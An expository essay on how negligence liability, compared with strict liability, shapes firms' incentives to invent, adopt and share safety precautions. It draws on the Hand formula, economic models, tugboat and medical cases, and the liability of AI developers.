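# How the negligence standard can discourage firms from developing and sharing better safety precautions

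## Reasonable care and the argument that it discourages safety innovation

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, it governs most risky activities by default, from driving to surgery to writing software. A firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing under this standard, even when somebody gets hurt.

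Economists have studied at length how the negligence rule affects how much care firms take. A narrower question is how it affects the development of better precautions, such as an improved brake, filter or alarm. These safety innovations lower the cost of taking care, the harm that remains despite it, or both. Some scholars argue that the rule gives firms little reason to look for such innovations and some reason to keep quiet about the ones they find.

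### The law in outline

A plaintiff in a negligence suit has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage. Duty is seldom hard to prove when the damage is to people's bodies or property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. Causation is harder to prove than it looks, because the plaintiff must trace the injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. If a company skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that running the test would have prevented the injury. Courts often relax that burden when the carelessness is plain, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

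Breach depends on the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court requires of a reasonable party in the defendant's position. Economists call it due care. California courts tell jurors only to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Courts everywhere accept custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, as evidence of the standard.

Judge Learned Hand gave the standard an algebraic form in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A tug had removed one of the lines holding some barges at a busy Manhattan pier, the remaining lines broke, and nobody was aboard to prevent the loss. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* sets out the reasoning by which Hand found the barge company at fault. He compared the burden of a precaution (B), here keeping an attendant on board, with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied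 by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

This is the Hand formula. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P has to mean the *drop* in probability that the precaution causes, since few precautions remove a danger altogether. Courts also need to weigh each further precaution separately. One coat of fireproof paint on a roof may be well worth its price, while a second coat costs more than the fires it would prevent. Judges and juries can rarely put numbers on the three quantities, but many lawyers treat the formula as the ideal that looser tests approximate.

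A firm that takes every precaution the formula requires will usually still cause some accidents. Under negligence, victims bear the expected harm from those accidents, which is called residual harm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated one consequence with taxis. Careful drivers do not pay for injuries to the pedestrians they still occasionally hit, so fares do not include that cost, and people take more rides than they would if it were included.

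Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so the fares in Shavell's example rise to reflect that cost. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and are reluctant to add to it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

American manufacturers also face product liability, which lawyers often describe as strict. The description fits manufacturing defects, such as one badly assembled unit, but it fits much less well for design defects, which are flaws in the product's whole design. Under a standard California instruction, jurors weigh the design's benefits against its risks, considering how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and the cost and other disadvantages of that design. This is close to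 Hand's comparison, with the alternative design in place of the precaution. In 1998 a California appeals court accordingly held that a jury could not find the design of a General Motors vehicle sound and also find the company negligent in designing it.

The overlap is incomplete, since California makes the manufacturer prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, and some states use a stricter test based on what consumers expect. But the feasible safer alternative matters most to an inventor, because a manufacturer that proves a safer design can work has supplied evidence against every later product that lacks it, including its own. Whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled, and Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

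### The argument in steps

Shavell's observation was about how much people drive. The argument about innovation extends it to research. According to this argument, a firm has little reason to look for new ways to reduce a cost it does not pay.

1. A firm that meets the standard of care does not pay for residual harm.
2. Someone invents a better precaution, and people outside the firm come to know of it.
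3. Courts find that the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, and begin to treat firms without it as careless.
4. The inventor and its rivals all bear the cost of the precaution. The benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been hurt, and whom careful firms were not compensating anyway.
5. The inventor therefore gains little from inventing the precaution, using it or publishing it, and may end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

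The argument contains two complaints. The first is that a careful firm saves no damages by preventing more accidents, which follows from the argument's opening step alone. The second is that an invention can lead to an added expense, but only if courts respond to it by raising the standard.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the clearest statement of the argument as it applies to AI, which is that negligence does not reward developers for finding new precautions. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, he notes, so much of the possible improvement lies in measures still to be found. He writes that negligence would require developers only to follow "well-established safety practices", whereas a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to search for new ones. Weil was replying to van der Merwe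 and colleagues, who give tort law a smaller role beside regulation. They had pointed out that negligence can push companies beyond the regulatory minimum, because courts hold it against a firm if it ignores its industry's safety standards. They are right, but this pressure applies only to precautions that much of the industry has already adopted.

The argument is also weaker for inventions that only make existing care cheaper, because the firm keeps the saving, at least until the lower cost leads courts to require more care. Economists have modelled these cases formally. One such paper, *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2013), recommends strict liability where injurers could adopt technology that reduces expected harm.

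### Researching, adopting and sharing

The conclusion that an inventor "gains little" combines three decisions that negligence may affect differently. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* uses an economic model with one firm that innovates and one that does not, and treats the incentive to innovate separately from the incentive to adopt.

A firm must fund safety research before it knows whether a better precaution exists. If it owes nothing for harm that still occurs when it takes reasonable care, it can't expect the research to save it money by reducing that harm. However, firms would do somewhat too little safety research under any liability rule, because other firms can use the results without paying for them. Weil himself treats AI safety research as a public good that may need prizes, subsidies or direct government funding. Too little safety research in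 an industry is therefore weak evidence against negligence in particular.

Whether negligence encourages firms to adopt a precaution depends on whether courts already require it. Before they do, a firm that installs the precaution bears its cost without avoiding any damages, and its use helps show that the precaution is practicable. Once courts require it, firms have a strong reason to adopt it, because any that hold out must pay for the accidents it would have prevented. So although negligence does little to reward the firm that invents a precaution, it may work well at getting other firms to adopt it.

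The argument's least certain prediction is that firms will share less. When a technique spreads to other firms by licence, publication or imitation, plaintiffs' lawyers can also learn that it exists. An inventor that does not want a stricter standard therefore has a reason to keep the technique secret. But an inventor that can apply the precaution more cheaply than its competitors might welcome a stricter standard, because the standard would raise their costs by more than its own. A firm might therefore research a technique and use it secretly, or publish it in the hope that courts will impose it on others.

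### What has to be true

The argument holds in full only if courts learn of the new precaution and quickly update the standard of care, careful firms in practice avoid paying for the harm that remains despite their care, and the inventor has no other reward. The histories of tugboats, table saws, cigarettes and anaesthesia, and the more recent record of AI developers, provide evidence on these premises.

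Courts learn about precautions mainly from the parties and their experts. Lawsuits therefore produce knowledge as well as compensation, and *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) examines how the tort system generates useful information about avoiding accidents. The supply of this information is uneven. In AI, much of the expertise sits inside the companies being sued, and Ramakrishnan warns that outside specialists often have friendships, shares or access to models that testifying would put at risk. If a technique stays secret, no court can require it. An inventor who expects to keep it secret therefore doesn't have to count the added expense of being required to use it, but still lacks a reward for developing it.

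Courts can also be slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a court rules. An inventor may therefore have a long time to use or license its technique before the standard changes.

Courts can also harm innovators by being slow to accept new precautions. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that judges rely so heavily on custom that they penalise firms for departing from it. They imagine a doctor who invents a safer way to stabilise the heads of accident victims. When her method fails, she risks liability, while colleagues who use the customary and more dangerous method can cite common practice in their defence. Parchomovsky and Stein expect some inventors to finish and even patent such improvements without bringing them to market.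 This differs from the numbered argument, in which the inventor suffers because courts are quick to demand her new precaution. Both problems can discourage invention, but a court is unlikely to cause both at once with the same device.

Whether careful firms avoid paying damages is disputed. Weil argues that developers are not liable in negligence for harm from AI behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court could not identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court took that view of medicines in 2014, holding that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that jurors would sympathise with a developer who said the harm could not have been prevented.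 He found no AI company that had tried this defence in a suit over a model's dangerous behaviour; the companies argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

That reply shows that developers may bear some of the residual harm, but well short of all of it. Legal error can also shift some of that harm to them. If a firm cannot be sure what a jury will later call reasonable, any accident may lead to a lawsuit, so an invention that prevents accidents saves legal costs and settlements even for a firm that believes it is careful. The more often careful firms pay, the more negligence resembles strict liability and the weaker the argument becomes.

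The argument's least plausible premise, taken literally, is that firms get no other reward for safety innovation. Inventors can hold patents and charge licence fees, and insurers may offer better terms to safer firms. Customers may pay for safety too, but Shavell shows that this depends heavily on what they know. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant will pay more at a cleaner one. If they know only the average risk across all restaurants, a cleaner kitchen earns its owner nothing extra. Buyers also have little selfish reason to pay for the protection of people outside the sale, such as the pedestrians in the taxi example. Reputation may fill part of the gap, since Ramakrishnan cites empirical work in which the bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the damages did. The argument can still hold in industries where all of these rewards are small compared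 with the cost of the research and of the stricter standard.

### A different worry: avoiding knowledge of one's own risks

Critics of tort law also say that it discourages firms from investigating the dangers of their own products. A company that tests thoroughly can cite its diligence in court, but its test records may also help a plaintiff prove what caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this concern about AI developers, and Ramakrishnan considers it one of the most serious defects of relying on tort law to govern them.

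The firm in that account fears evidence of a hazard, while the firm in the innovation argument has too little to gain from a remedy. Strict liability is the usual proposal for rewarding safety innovation, because it makes firms pay for harm that occurs even when they take reasonable care. But on Ramakrishnan's analysis, it would only partly remove the fear of evidence and could make it worse, since proof that a product caused an injury costs a firm more when the firm cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Both problems arise in safety evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. A better evaluation is a new precaution that courts might come to require of every developer, and its results are a record of what the developer knew.

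## What economic models say about inventing and sharing safer technology

When the available precautions are fixed, the liability rule may make little difference to how much care firms take. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, model robots that can injure bystanders and find that manufacturers and users both take efficient care whichever liability rule applies to them.

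The liability rules have different effects when firms can also improve the precautions. The German economist Alfred Endres and his co-authors have developed much of this theory, usually with polluting factories as the injurers and a limit on pollution as the standard of care. An early paper, Endres and Bertram's *The development of care technology under liability law* (2006), left out market power and imitation between firms, which later papers added.

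### A worked example

Suppose a factory's usual precaution costs 5 a year and leaves expected harm of 20 to its neighbours. An engineer finds a better precaution that costs 12 and leaves expected harm of 4. The total cost of precaution and harm falls from 25 to 16, so the invention is worth 9 a year to society.

Under strict liability the factory pays for both the harm and the precaution, so its own cost also falls from 25 to 16, and it keeps the whole gain of 9. It would spend up to 9 a year on research certain to find the precaution, and up to 4.5 on research with an even chance of finding it.

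Under negligence, a careful factory pays only for its precautions. The better precaution costs 7 more and reduces expected harm by 16, so the Hand formula requires it once courts know about it. The factory's cost then rises from 5 to 12. If it refused, it would pay 5 for the old precaution and 16 for the accidents that the new one would have prevented. It complies, and ends up 7 worse off for having made the discovery.

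The result is different if the engineer finds a way to provide the *old* precaution for 3 instead of 5. Harm stays at 20, so courts have no new precaution to require, and the factory saves 2 under either rule.

| | Better precaution (costs 12, leaves harm of 4) | Cheaper old precaution (costs 3, leaves harm of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 25 → 16, gain of 9 | 25 → 23, gain of 2 |
| Factory under strict liability | 25 → 16, gain of 9 | 25 → 23, gain of 2 |
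| Factory under negligence | 5 → 12, loss of 7 | 5 → 3, gain of 2 |

A factory that could afford only one of these research projects would choose the better precaution under strict liability and the cheaper old one under negligence. Endres and Friehe (2013) prove a general result of this kind in *Led on the Wrong Track?*. In their model, polluters choose the innovation that is best for society under strict liability, but negligence can lead them to the wrong kind of innovation as well as the wrong amount.

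### How an invention moves the standard

The loss of 7 arises because the court reacts to the invention. *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) models this reaction for a firm without competitors. The firm can invest in equipment that catches pollution after the plant has produced it, such as a scrubber on a chimney. It can also invest in a cleaner production process, which creates less pollution. After seeing the firm's technology, the court requires the firm to catch pollution up to the point where catching one more unit would cost as much as the harm that unit would do.

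Let x be the amount of cleaning the court requires, α the quality of the cleaning equipment, and g the cost of cleaning, which depends on both. A small improvement in α is then worth this much to a firm that complies:

−∂g/∂α − (∂g/∂x)(∂x/∂α)

The term −∂g/∂α is what the firm saves on the cleaning it already does. The rest of the expression is what it pays for the extra cleaning that the court requires because cleaning has become cheaper. A strictly liable firm keeps the full saving because it already chooses the amount of cleaning that minimises the sum of cleaning costs and damages, so a slight change in that amount makes no difference to it. If the extra cleaning costs enough, a firm under negligence may not invest in better equipment at all.

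A cleaner process, by contrast, lowers the standard, because the court requires less cleaning from a plant that produces less pollution. In this model, a monopolist that complies with the standard does not pay for the harm, so its only reason to invest in a cleaner process is to reduce the cleaning required. For any given output and amount of cleaning, the firm invests less in both kinds of technology under negligence than under strict liability.

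Strict liability does not lead a monopolist to do the ideal amount of research either. A monopolist restricts its output to keep its price high, so it pollutes less and gains less from cleaner technology. When technology is fixed, negligence can even be the better rule, because a monopolist that pays no damages produces more, which partly offsets its restriction of output.

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, also found that negligence can be better for encouraging research. They modelled a monopolist developing products such as self-driving cars, and calibrated the model to the American car market. The firm chooses how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what price to charge. In the model, stricter liability improved safety in the long run but reduced early safety investment and slowed the spread of the cars. Liability based on negligence encouraged early investment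 without reducing later safety. This firm is rewarded by selling a new product, which the factory in the worked example cannot do.

All these effects depend on the court setting the standard after the firm decides whether to innovate. Suppose instead that a legislature had announced that every factory must reduce its expected harm to 4, before anyone knew how to do so. Each factory would pay 5 for the old precaution and 16 in damages for the excess harm, or 21 in total. An inventor would cut its cost to 12 and gain 9, as under strict liability. Negligence courts seldom work this way, because they judge defendants by the precautions available at the time. Setting the standard early is not always better, however. Endres and Friehe (2012), in *Generalized Progress of Abatement Technology*, compared standards set before innovation with standards set after it. Under negligence, the better timing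 for society depends on whether it most needs better cleaning equipment, better production methods or both.

### Licences, secrecy and imitation

Suppose a second factory also uses the old precaution. Under strict liability, the new technique would cut that factory's cost from 25 to 16, so it would pay up to 9 for a licence. The inventor could gain as much as 18 in total, which equals society's gain when both factories use the technique. Strict liability therefore gives an inventor with a good patent a reason to share the technique.

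Under negligence, the second factory pays 5 while nobody knows of the technique and 12 once courts require it. It would therefore pay up to 7 to keep the technique secret. Secrecy saves the two factories 14 in total but raises their neighbours' expected harm by 32.

A patent can give the inventor a reason to share the technique. Once courts require the technique, the second factory needs a licence and would pay up to 9 for it. At that price its total cost is 21, the same as if it kept the old precaution and compensated the victims of preventable accidents. A court that counted the fee as part of the burden would also stop requiring the technique at that price, because the extra burden would reach 16. The inventor could lose 7 on its own factory and collect nearly 9 from each competitor, so even one licensee might leave it slightly better off. But this works only if competitors cannot design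 around the patent and courts are willing to make them buy from a rival. An inventor that publishes the technique for free use collects no fees and loses 7.

Endres and Friehe (2011), in *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law*, compare strict liability and negligence more generally. When an invention makes each further unit of cleaning cheaper, however much a firm already does, firms have the ideal incentive to share it under strict liability and too little under negligence. But negligence may encourage sharing better than strict liability for inventions that make the early units of cleaning cheaper and the last ones more expensive.

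An invention of that kind can lower the standard. Suppose courts already require a precaution that costs 12 and leaves harm of 4, and someone finds a simpler one that costs 4 and leaves harm of 8. Keeping the more thorough precaution would now cost 8 more and prevent only 4 of harm, so courts should stop requiring it. A factory under negligence saves 8 by switching and would pay up to 8 for a licence. A strictly liable factory saves only 4, because it also pays for the additional harm. Negligence thus gives firms a strong incentive to spread inventions that let them take less precaution. In this example the incentive is too strong, because the factory saves 8 while society gains only 4.

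Under strict liability, firms have too little incentive to develop better precautions that others can copy for free. If the second factory can copy the inventor's precaution, society gains 18 but the inventor gains only 9, so it will turn down a research project that costs 12. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, found that negligence reduces this problem, provided that courts set the standard close enough to the best level of care attainable when firms can copy one another. A plausible reason is that a demanding standard leads firms to look for cheaper ways to meet it, even when others will copy what they find. Courts would find such a standard hard to set, because they would have to judge how much care the industry ought to take given that imitation has held back research.

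Safety research costs money now and prevents accidents later, so a firm that discounts the future more heavily than society does will undervalue it. Endres, Bertram and Rundshagen (2007) showed that the ranking of liability rules varies with the size of the gap between the firm's discount rate and society's.

### When careful firms still pay

The loss of 7 assumes that a careful factory never pays for an accident. Suppose instead that legal errors, settlements and lawyers' fees cost it a share s of the residual harm. The factory's cost is 5 + 20s with the old precaution and 12 + 4s with the new one, so the invention brings it

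(5 + 20s) − (12 + 4s) = 16s − 7

The factory loses 7 when s is zero and gains 9 when s is one, as it does under strict liability. It breaks even when s is 7/16, or about 0.44. If it pays a quarter of the residual harm, it still loses 3.

Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, credit Richard Craswell and John Calfee with a formal 1986 model of how uncertainty about the standard makes negligence resemble strict liability. Judging by the worked example, the resemblance may have to be quite close. A firm that pays for almost half the harm it causes while taking reasonable care is already far from textbook negligence, under which it would pay for none.

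But the break-even share depends on the invention, since it generally equals the added cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents. If the better precaution cost 6 instead of 12, with the same effect on harm, the factory would gain from it whenever s exceeded 1/16, or about 0.06. Even occasional legal errors could then make safety research worthwhile. The negligence standard is therefore most likely to discourage precautions that are worth having but expensive, since a firm can gain from cheap and highly effective ones even if it bears only a small share of residual harm.

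When buyers bear a product's risks and are well informed about them, they can give its manufacturer the incentive for safety that courts would otherwise provide. In Daughety and Reinganum's simplest model, buyers subtract the loss they expect to bear from the price they will pay. Even a manufacturer that is never liable could therefore charge 16 more if it cut the expected harm from 20 to 4, and would gain 9. The factory gets no such reward because the neighbours it harms are not its customers.

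### Raising competitors' costs

An inventor with lower costs than its competitors may welcome a stricter standard, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose the better precaution costs the inventor 6 and each competitor 12. Once courts require it, the inventor's cost rises by 1 and each competitor's by 7.

Whether the advantage is worth the extra 1 depends on how the firms compete. Treat the figures as costs per unit sold, and take a market with two firms that each decide how much to produce. This is the standard model of Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French economist. If the price is a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output, a firm with unit cost c whose competitor has unit cost k earns

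(a − 2c + k)² / 9b

A firm's own cost affects its profit twice as much as its competitor's cost does. A stricter standard therefore benefits the inventor if it adds more than twice as much to the competitor's cost as to the inventor's. Here it adds seven times as much. With a at 50 and b at 1, the inventor's profit rises from 225 to about 278, while the competitor's falls from 225 to about 114. If both firms had to pay 12, each would earn about 160. The inventor gains from the stricter standard as long as its own cost of meeting it is below 8.5.

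Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, built a fuller model with a regulator in place of a court. The regulator announces a pollution standard, and firms invest in cheaper ways of meeting it. The regulator then revises the standard in light of what they have achieved, before the firms compete for customers. The standard that courts apply can also change after firms innovate, because no judge can promise that a later jury will ignore a new technique.

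In this model, the more firms achieve through innovation, the more the regulator demands of them. Puller calls this drawback the ratchet effect, and it is the only effect a monopolist has to consider. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research, although it would do some if the regulator could commit to the original standard. The regulator achieves 83% of the possible improvement in welfare without this commitment, compared with 98% with it.

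With two equal firms, the ratchet matters much less. Innovation falls only from 0.10 to 0.08 on Puller's scale when the regulator cannot commit itself, and 99% of the possible improvement remains. If one firm holds back, the other might innovate and leave it facing a standard it cannot meet cheaply. This result is the most direct challenge to the view that flexible standards discourage research, although Puller warns that his results are sensitive to the equations and numbers he chose.

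The challenge weakens when firms can copy each other. As more of each firm's technology leaks to the other, both do less research, and they stop when 80% of it leaks. A firm that hopes to raise its competitors' costs should therefore publicize that a precaution works but keep secret how to apply it cheaply.

A larger cost advantage does not always strengthen a firm's incentive to innovate. In Puller's model, when one firm's costs are only moderately higher than the other's, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, so the low-cost firm has almost no reason to innovate. When the gap is wider, the low-cost firm innovates heavily, the regulator sets a very strict standard, and the high-cost firm leaves the market. A court would probably be less inclined to relax the standard, because the Hand formula does not include the number of competitors that survive.

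Puller gives two examples from environmental regulation. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal presented research to California's air regulator indicating that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline. It did not mention that it had applied for a patent. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with key parts of the application, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent. In the second example, DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. It then supported international limits on chlorofluorocarbons when smaller producers were far behind in developing substitutes.

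Both companies dealt with officials who could write a rule for a whole industry. The strategy is slower and less certain under negligence, because the inventor has to wait until a competitor's accident leads to a lawsuit and a court finds that the competitor should have used the new technique.

Competitors may try to prevent such a contest by doing their research together. Puller notes that joint research can suppress innovation if the members do all their research that way, but he sees less danger if they remain free to work alone. The large carmakers and oil refiners began a joint project on cleaner gasoline in 1989, and Unocal did its own research at the same time.

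The strategy also depends on whether courts hold the whole industry to one standard. Suppose the better precaution would cost competitors 25, which is 20 more than they spend now, but prevent only 16 in harm. A court that considered each firm's own costs would excuse them and hold only the inventor to the higher standard. If the court instead set an industry-wide standard based on the inventor's costs, competitors would find it cheaper to pay damages for preventable accidents than to comply, but their costs would still rise from 5 to 21.

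Endres and Friehe (2012), in *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, modeled research by two competing firms. They found that the firms' research incentives under negligence depend on whether the standard is firm-specific or industry-wide, when the policy maker sets it, and whether precautions are durable, like a guard built into a machine, or must be repeated, like a monthly inspection. It is therefore too strong to say that negligence always discourages competing firms from safety research.

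### Suppliers that pay no damages

A company that does not run a factory loses nothing when courts require factories to take more precautions. Such a company might be a specialist supplier that develops the better precaution and sells it as a device. It is not liable for its customers' accidents under either strict liability or negligence, so it profits only from sales. Strictly liable factories would buy the device at once, paying up to 9 more than the 12 it costs to provide. Factories under negligence would pay about the same price, but only once courts required the device.

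Such a supplier has a strong reason to tell courts about its invention, but it has trouble finding its first customers, as the inventor of a safer table saw did.

Endres and Friehe (2012), in *Market Power in the Eco-industry*, examine how much equipment polluters buy from suppliers that have market power. Strictly liable polluters buy too little, presumably because high prices make paying damages more attractive. Under negligence with firm-specific standards, polluters buy the right amount for their level of output, but under an industry-wide standard most do not. Firm-specific standards therefore work best for getting suppliers' equipment into use, but they may also excuse high-cost competitors, which would frustrate an inventor that wants to burden those competitors.

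### When courts know less

Many of these results assume that courts find out about an invention and assess it correctly. If courts instead learn of the better precaution only with probability r, the inventor's expected loss under negligence falls to 7r, or 0.7 if r is 0.1. The inventor still gains nothing from the invention, because it would keep using the old precaution unless the law required the new one.

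They do not change the break-even share of 0.44 either. A firm that pays more than that share of residual harm would adopt the precaution even if courts did not know about it, while a firm that pays less would not adopt it voluntarily. The gain of 2 from providing the old precaution more cheaply also remains, because it does not depend on courts noticing the improvement.

Strict liability requires courts to know less about technology, because they need only trace the harm to the firm and put a value on it. Firms may still expect to pay less than the harm they cause, because victims do not always sue and courts can underestimate the damage (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014, *It's All in the Mix!*). If a strictly liable factory pays only a share s of the harm, the better precaution is again worth 16s − 7 to it. When that figure is negative, the factory can ignore the invention without loss,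 because no standard obliges it to adopt the precaution. Weakly enforced strict liability can therefore leave an inventor without a reward, but unlike negligence, it does not make the inventor worse off.

Strict liability is less clearly the better rule overall. Endres and colleagues modelled two firms that benefit from each other's research, one of which can do research more cheaply. The policy maker sees what each firm does but not what its research costs, and offers both the same research subsidy. Negligence outperforms strict liability under fairly mild conditions, and a version of negligence that also prescribes a level of technology does better still. However, Endres and colleagues assume that the two firms do not compete for customers. They also assume that the policy maker knows how harmful the firms' pollution is, what better technology is worth to them and how far research spreads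 between them, although few courts know that much about the industries that come before them.

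## Tugboat radios: when one firm's practice binds the others

A new precaution can burden the firm that invents it only if courts will require precautions that most of the trade does not yet use. American lawyers usually cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) to show that courts can do this. Learned Hand wrote the opinion, which concerned lost barges, fifteen years before he set out his formula in *Carroll Towing*, another lost-barge case.

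### Two tugs without a forecast

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next morning, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow off the New Jersey coast.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast two forecasts a day. On March 8 the morning forecast of increasing winds helped persuade the masters of four other tows to put into the Breakwater, and the evening forecast predicted worse weather. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither, because their radio receivers were not working. The masters owned the sets themselves, and the company that owned the tugs neither supplied nor checked them.

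Tug companies had not generally adopted radios, and Hand considered whether that excused the owner. He found that only one line supplied them, while the rest relied on crews to bring their own. He reasoned that a trade's usual practice is persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. There was also no custom to defer to here, since some tugs had radios and others did not, so the court could at least say that the adopters "were right, and the others too slack". A receiver cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and warned of dangers that a tug could not learn about otherwise.

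Hand's remark about the adopters matters most for safety innovation because it lets a plaintiff use one company's precaution as evidence against all its competitors. The conduct of other tows also helped prove causation by showing what masters did when they had heard a forecast.

But the line that supplied radios lost nothing by the ruling, because it was already paying for them and now its competitors had to pay too. The case therefore supports the claim that courts raise the standard, but not the claim that the innovator ends up worse off. In the factory example, a stricter standard costs the inventor 7 only if the inventor would otherwise have left its invention unused.

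### Was radio already the custom?

In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, Epstein (1992) challenged Hand's account of the facts. According to Hemel, both Epstein and the team of William Landes and Richard Posner reviewed the case record and concluded that at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast carried radios. This is consistent with Hand's finding about the single line if most of the radios belonged to crews, as they did on the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. Even so, if nine tugs in ten had a radio, the case is a poor example of one adopter binding a trade, because the court was holding a small minority to a precaution that nearly everyone already thought worthwhile.

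Epstein also objected to the principle, calling the opinion "a populist manifesto", and in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* he continued to defend custom across much of tort law. Landes and Posner argued that cargo owners would pay more for a safer tow, so if radios cost much less than the losses they prevented, tug companies should have bought them without a court ruling. Writing as a judge in 1993, Posner said that courts should not defer to custom when an industry endangers strangers, but that customers can bargain for the care they want.

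Hemel replies that sensible companies may not know that a precaution is worth its price. Suppose that a radio costs 7 and that a tug without one faces an expected loss of 10. The radio will prevent either 9 or 1 of that loss, and owners think the two equally likely. The expected benefit is 5, so nobody buys a radio. A study costing 2 could show which figure is right. If it is 9, which has an even chance, buying a radio leaves the owner 2 better off. The study is therefore worth 1 to the owner of a single tug, who will not pay for it, but it is worth 3 to three such owners together, who would gain by sharing the cost. A published judgment can give the whole trade this evidence.

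Hemel's explanation is plausible for 1928, when radio was new. It also means that a trade can be slow to adopt a precaution for reasons unrelated to liability, because the model's result holds even when the owner pays for every loss.

### A test that the profession did not require

Washington's Supreme Court went further than Hand in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, when they fitted her with contact lenses. They attributed her later complaints to the lenses and did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968. She was 32 and had glaucoma, in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve, and she had lost almost all her peripheral vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

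Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Glaucoma affected perhaps one in 25,000 people of that age, compared with 2 to 3% of older people. The trial court entered judgment for the doctors. The Supreme Court quoted Hand's passage on custom, ruled that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, and ordered a new trial limited to damages.

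Justice Hunter, who wrote the main opinion, stressed that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, but he did not work through the Hand formula. If each test cost $5, finding one case among 25,000 younger patients would cost $125,000, before any follow-up tests. Saving somebody's sight may well be worth that much, but this is less obvious than it seems from the price of a single test. Justice Utter and two colleagues agreed with the result but admitted that it approached strict liability, since the doctors had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed.

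Hand could at least point to one line that supplied radios, while the Washington court mentioned no ophthalmologist who routinely tested younger patients. The court was willing to require a precaution that nobody in the trade was known to take, so an inventor could not count on escaping a stricter standard by leaving its technique unused. However, the test was old, and doctors already gave it to everyone over 40. A court might be more hesitant to require a technique without that history.

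The ruling survived in Washington but did not spread widely to other states. The Washington legislature responded in 1975 with a statute, RCW 4.24.290, that holds doctors to the skill, care and learning that others in the profession possess. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that the *Helling* rule still applied, because doctors may possess more skill than they customarily use.

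Elsewhere, the traditional rule made doctors' own customary practice the standard, a privilege other trades do not have. Peters (2024) argues that many states have since abandoned the rule and that others ignore it in practice. He endorses a new provision of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, under which jurors consider medical custom but need not follow it. Satz and Vertinsky (2025) reviewed cases and statutes in *Customary Corruption* and found that custom still plays a critical part in most states. They want courts to stop treating it as decisive when doctors prescribe drugs. Even on Peters's account, courts have moved more towards Hand's view of custom than towards *Helling*, in which the judges decided the question of negligence themselves instead of leaving it to the jury.

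### When custom protects the old method

Parchomovsky and Stein consider courts that rely on custom and reach nearly the opposite diagnosis. In their view, such courts tax innovators and subsidise firms that copy conventional technology. In their example of the doctor with a safer way of stabilising accident victims' heads, her method injures 2% of patients, the customary method injures 5%, and the two cost the same. Among 1,000 patients, she would cause 20 injuries instead of 50. The damages doctors pay for those injuries depend on which methods courts accept.

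| Methods that courts accept | Doctor using the new method pays for | Doctor using the customary method pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Customary only | 20 injuries | None |
| Both | None | None |
| New only | None | Up to 50 injuries |

Parchomovsky and Stein fear the outcome in the first row, in which a doctor prevents 30 injuries and pays for the 20 that remain. They point to several rules that make it likely. Courts presume that a defendant who departed from a safety custom was negligent. *Res ipsa loquitur* lets jurors infer negligence from an unusual accident, and a defendant who took conventional precautions can rebut that inference more easily than one who tried something new. Many state courts also follow the *Frye* rule, which excludes expert testimony outside the scientific consensus, so the inventor may be unable to call an expert to explain why her method is better.

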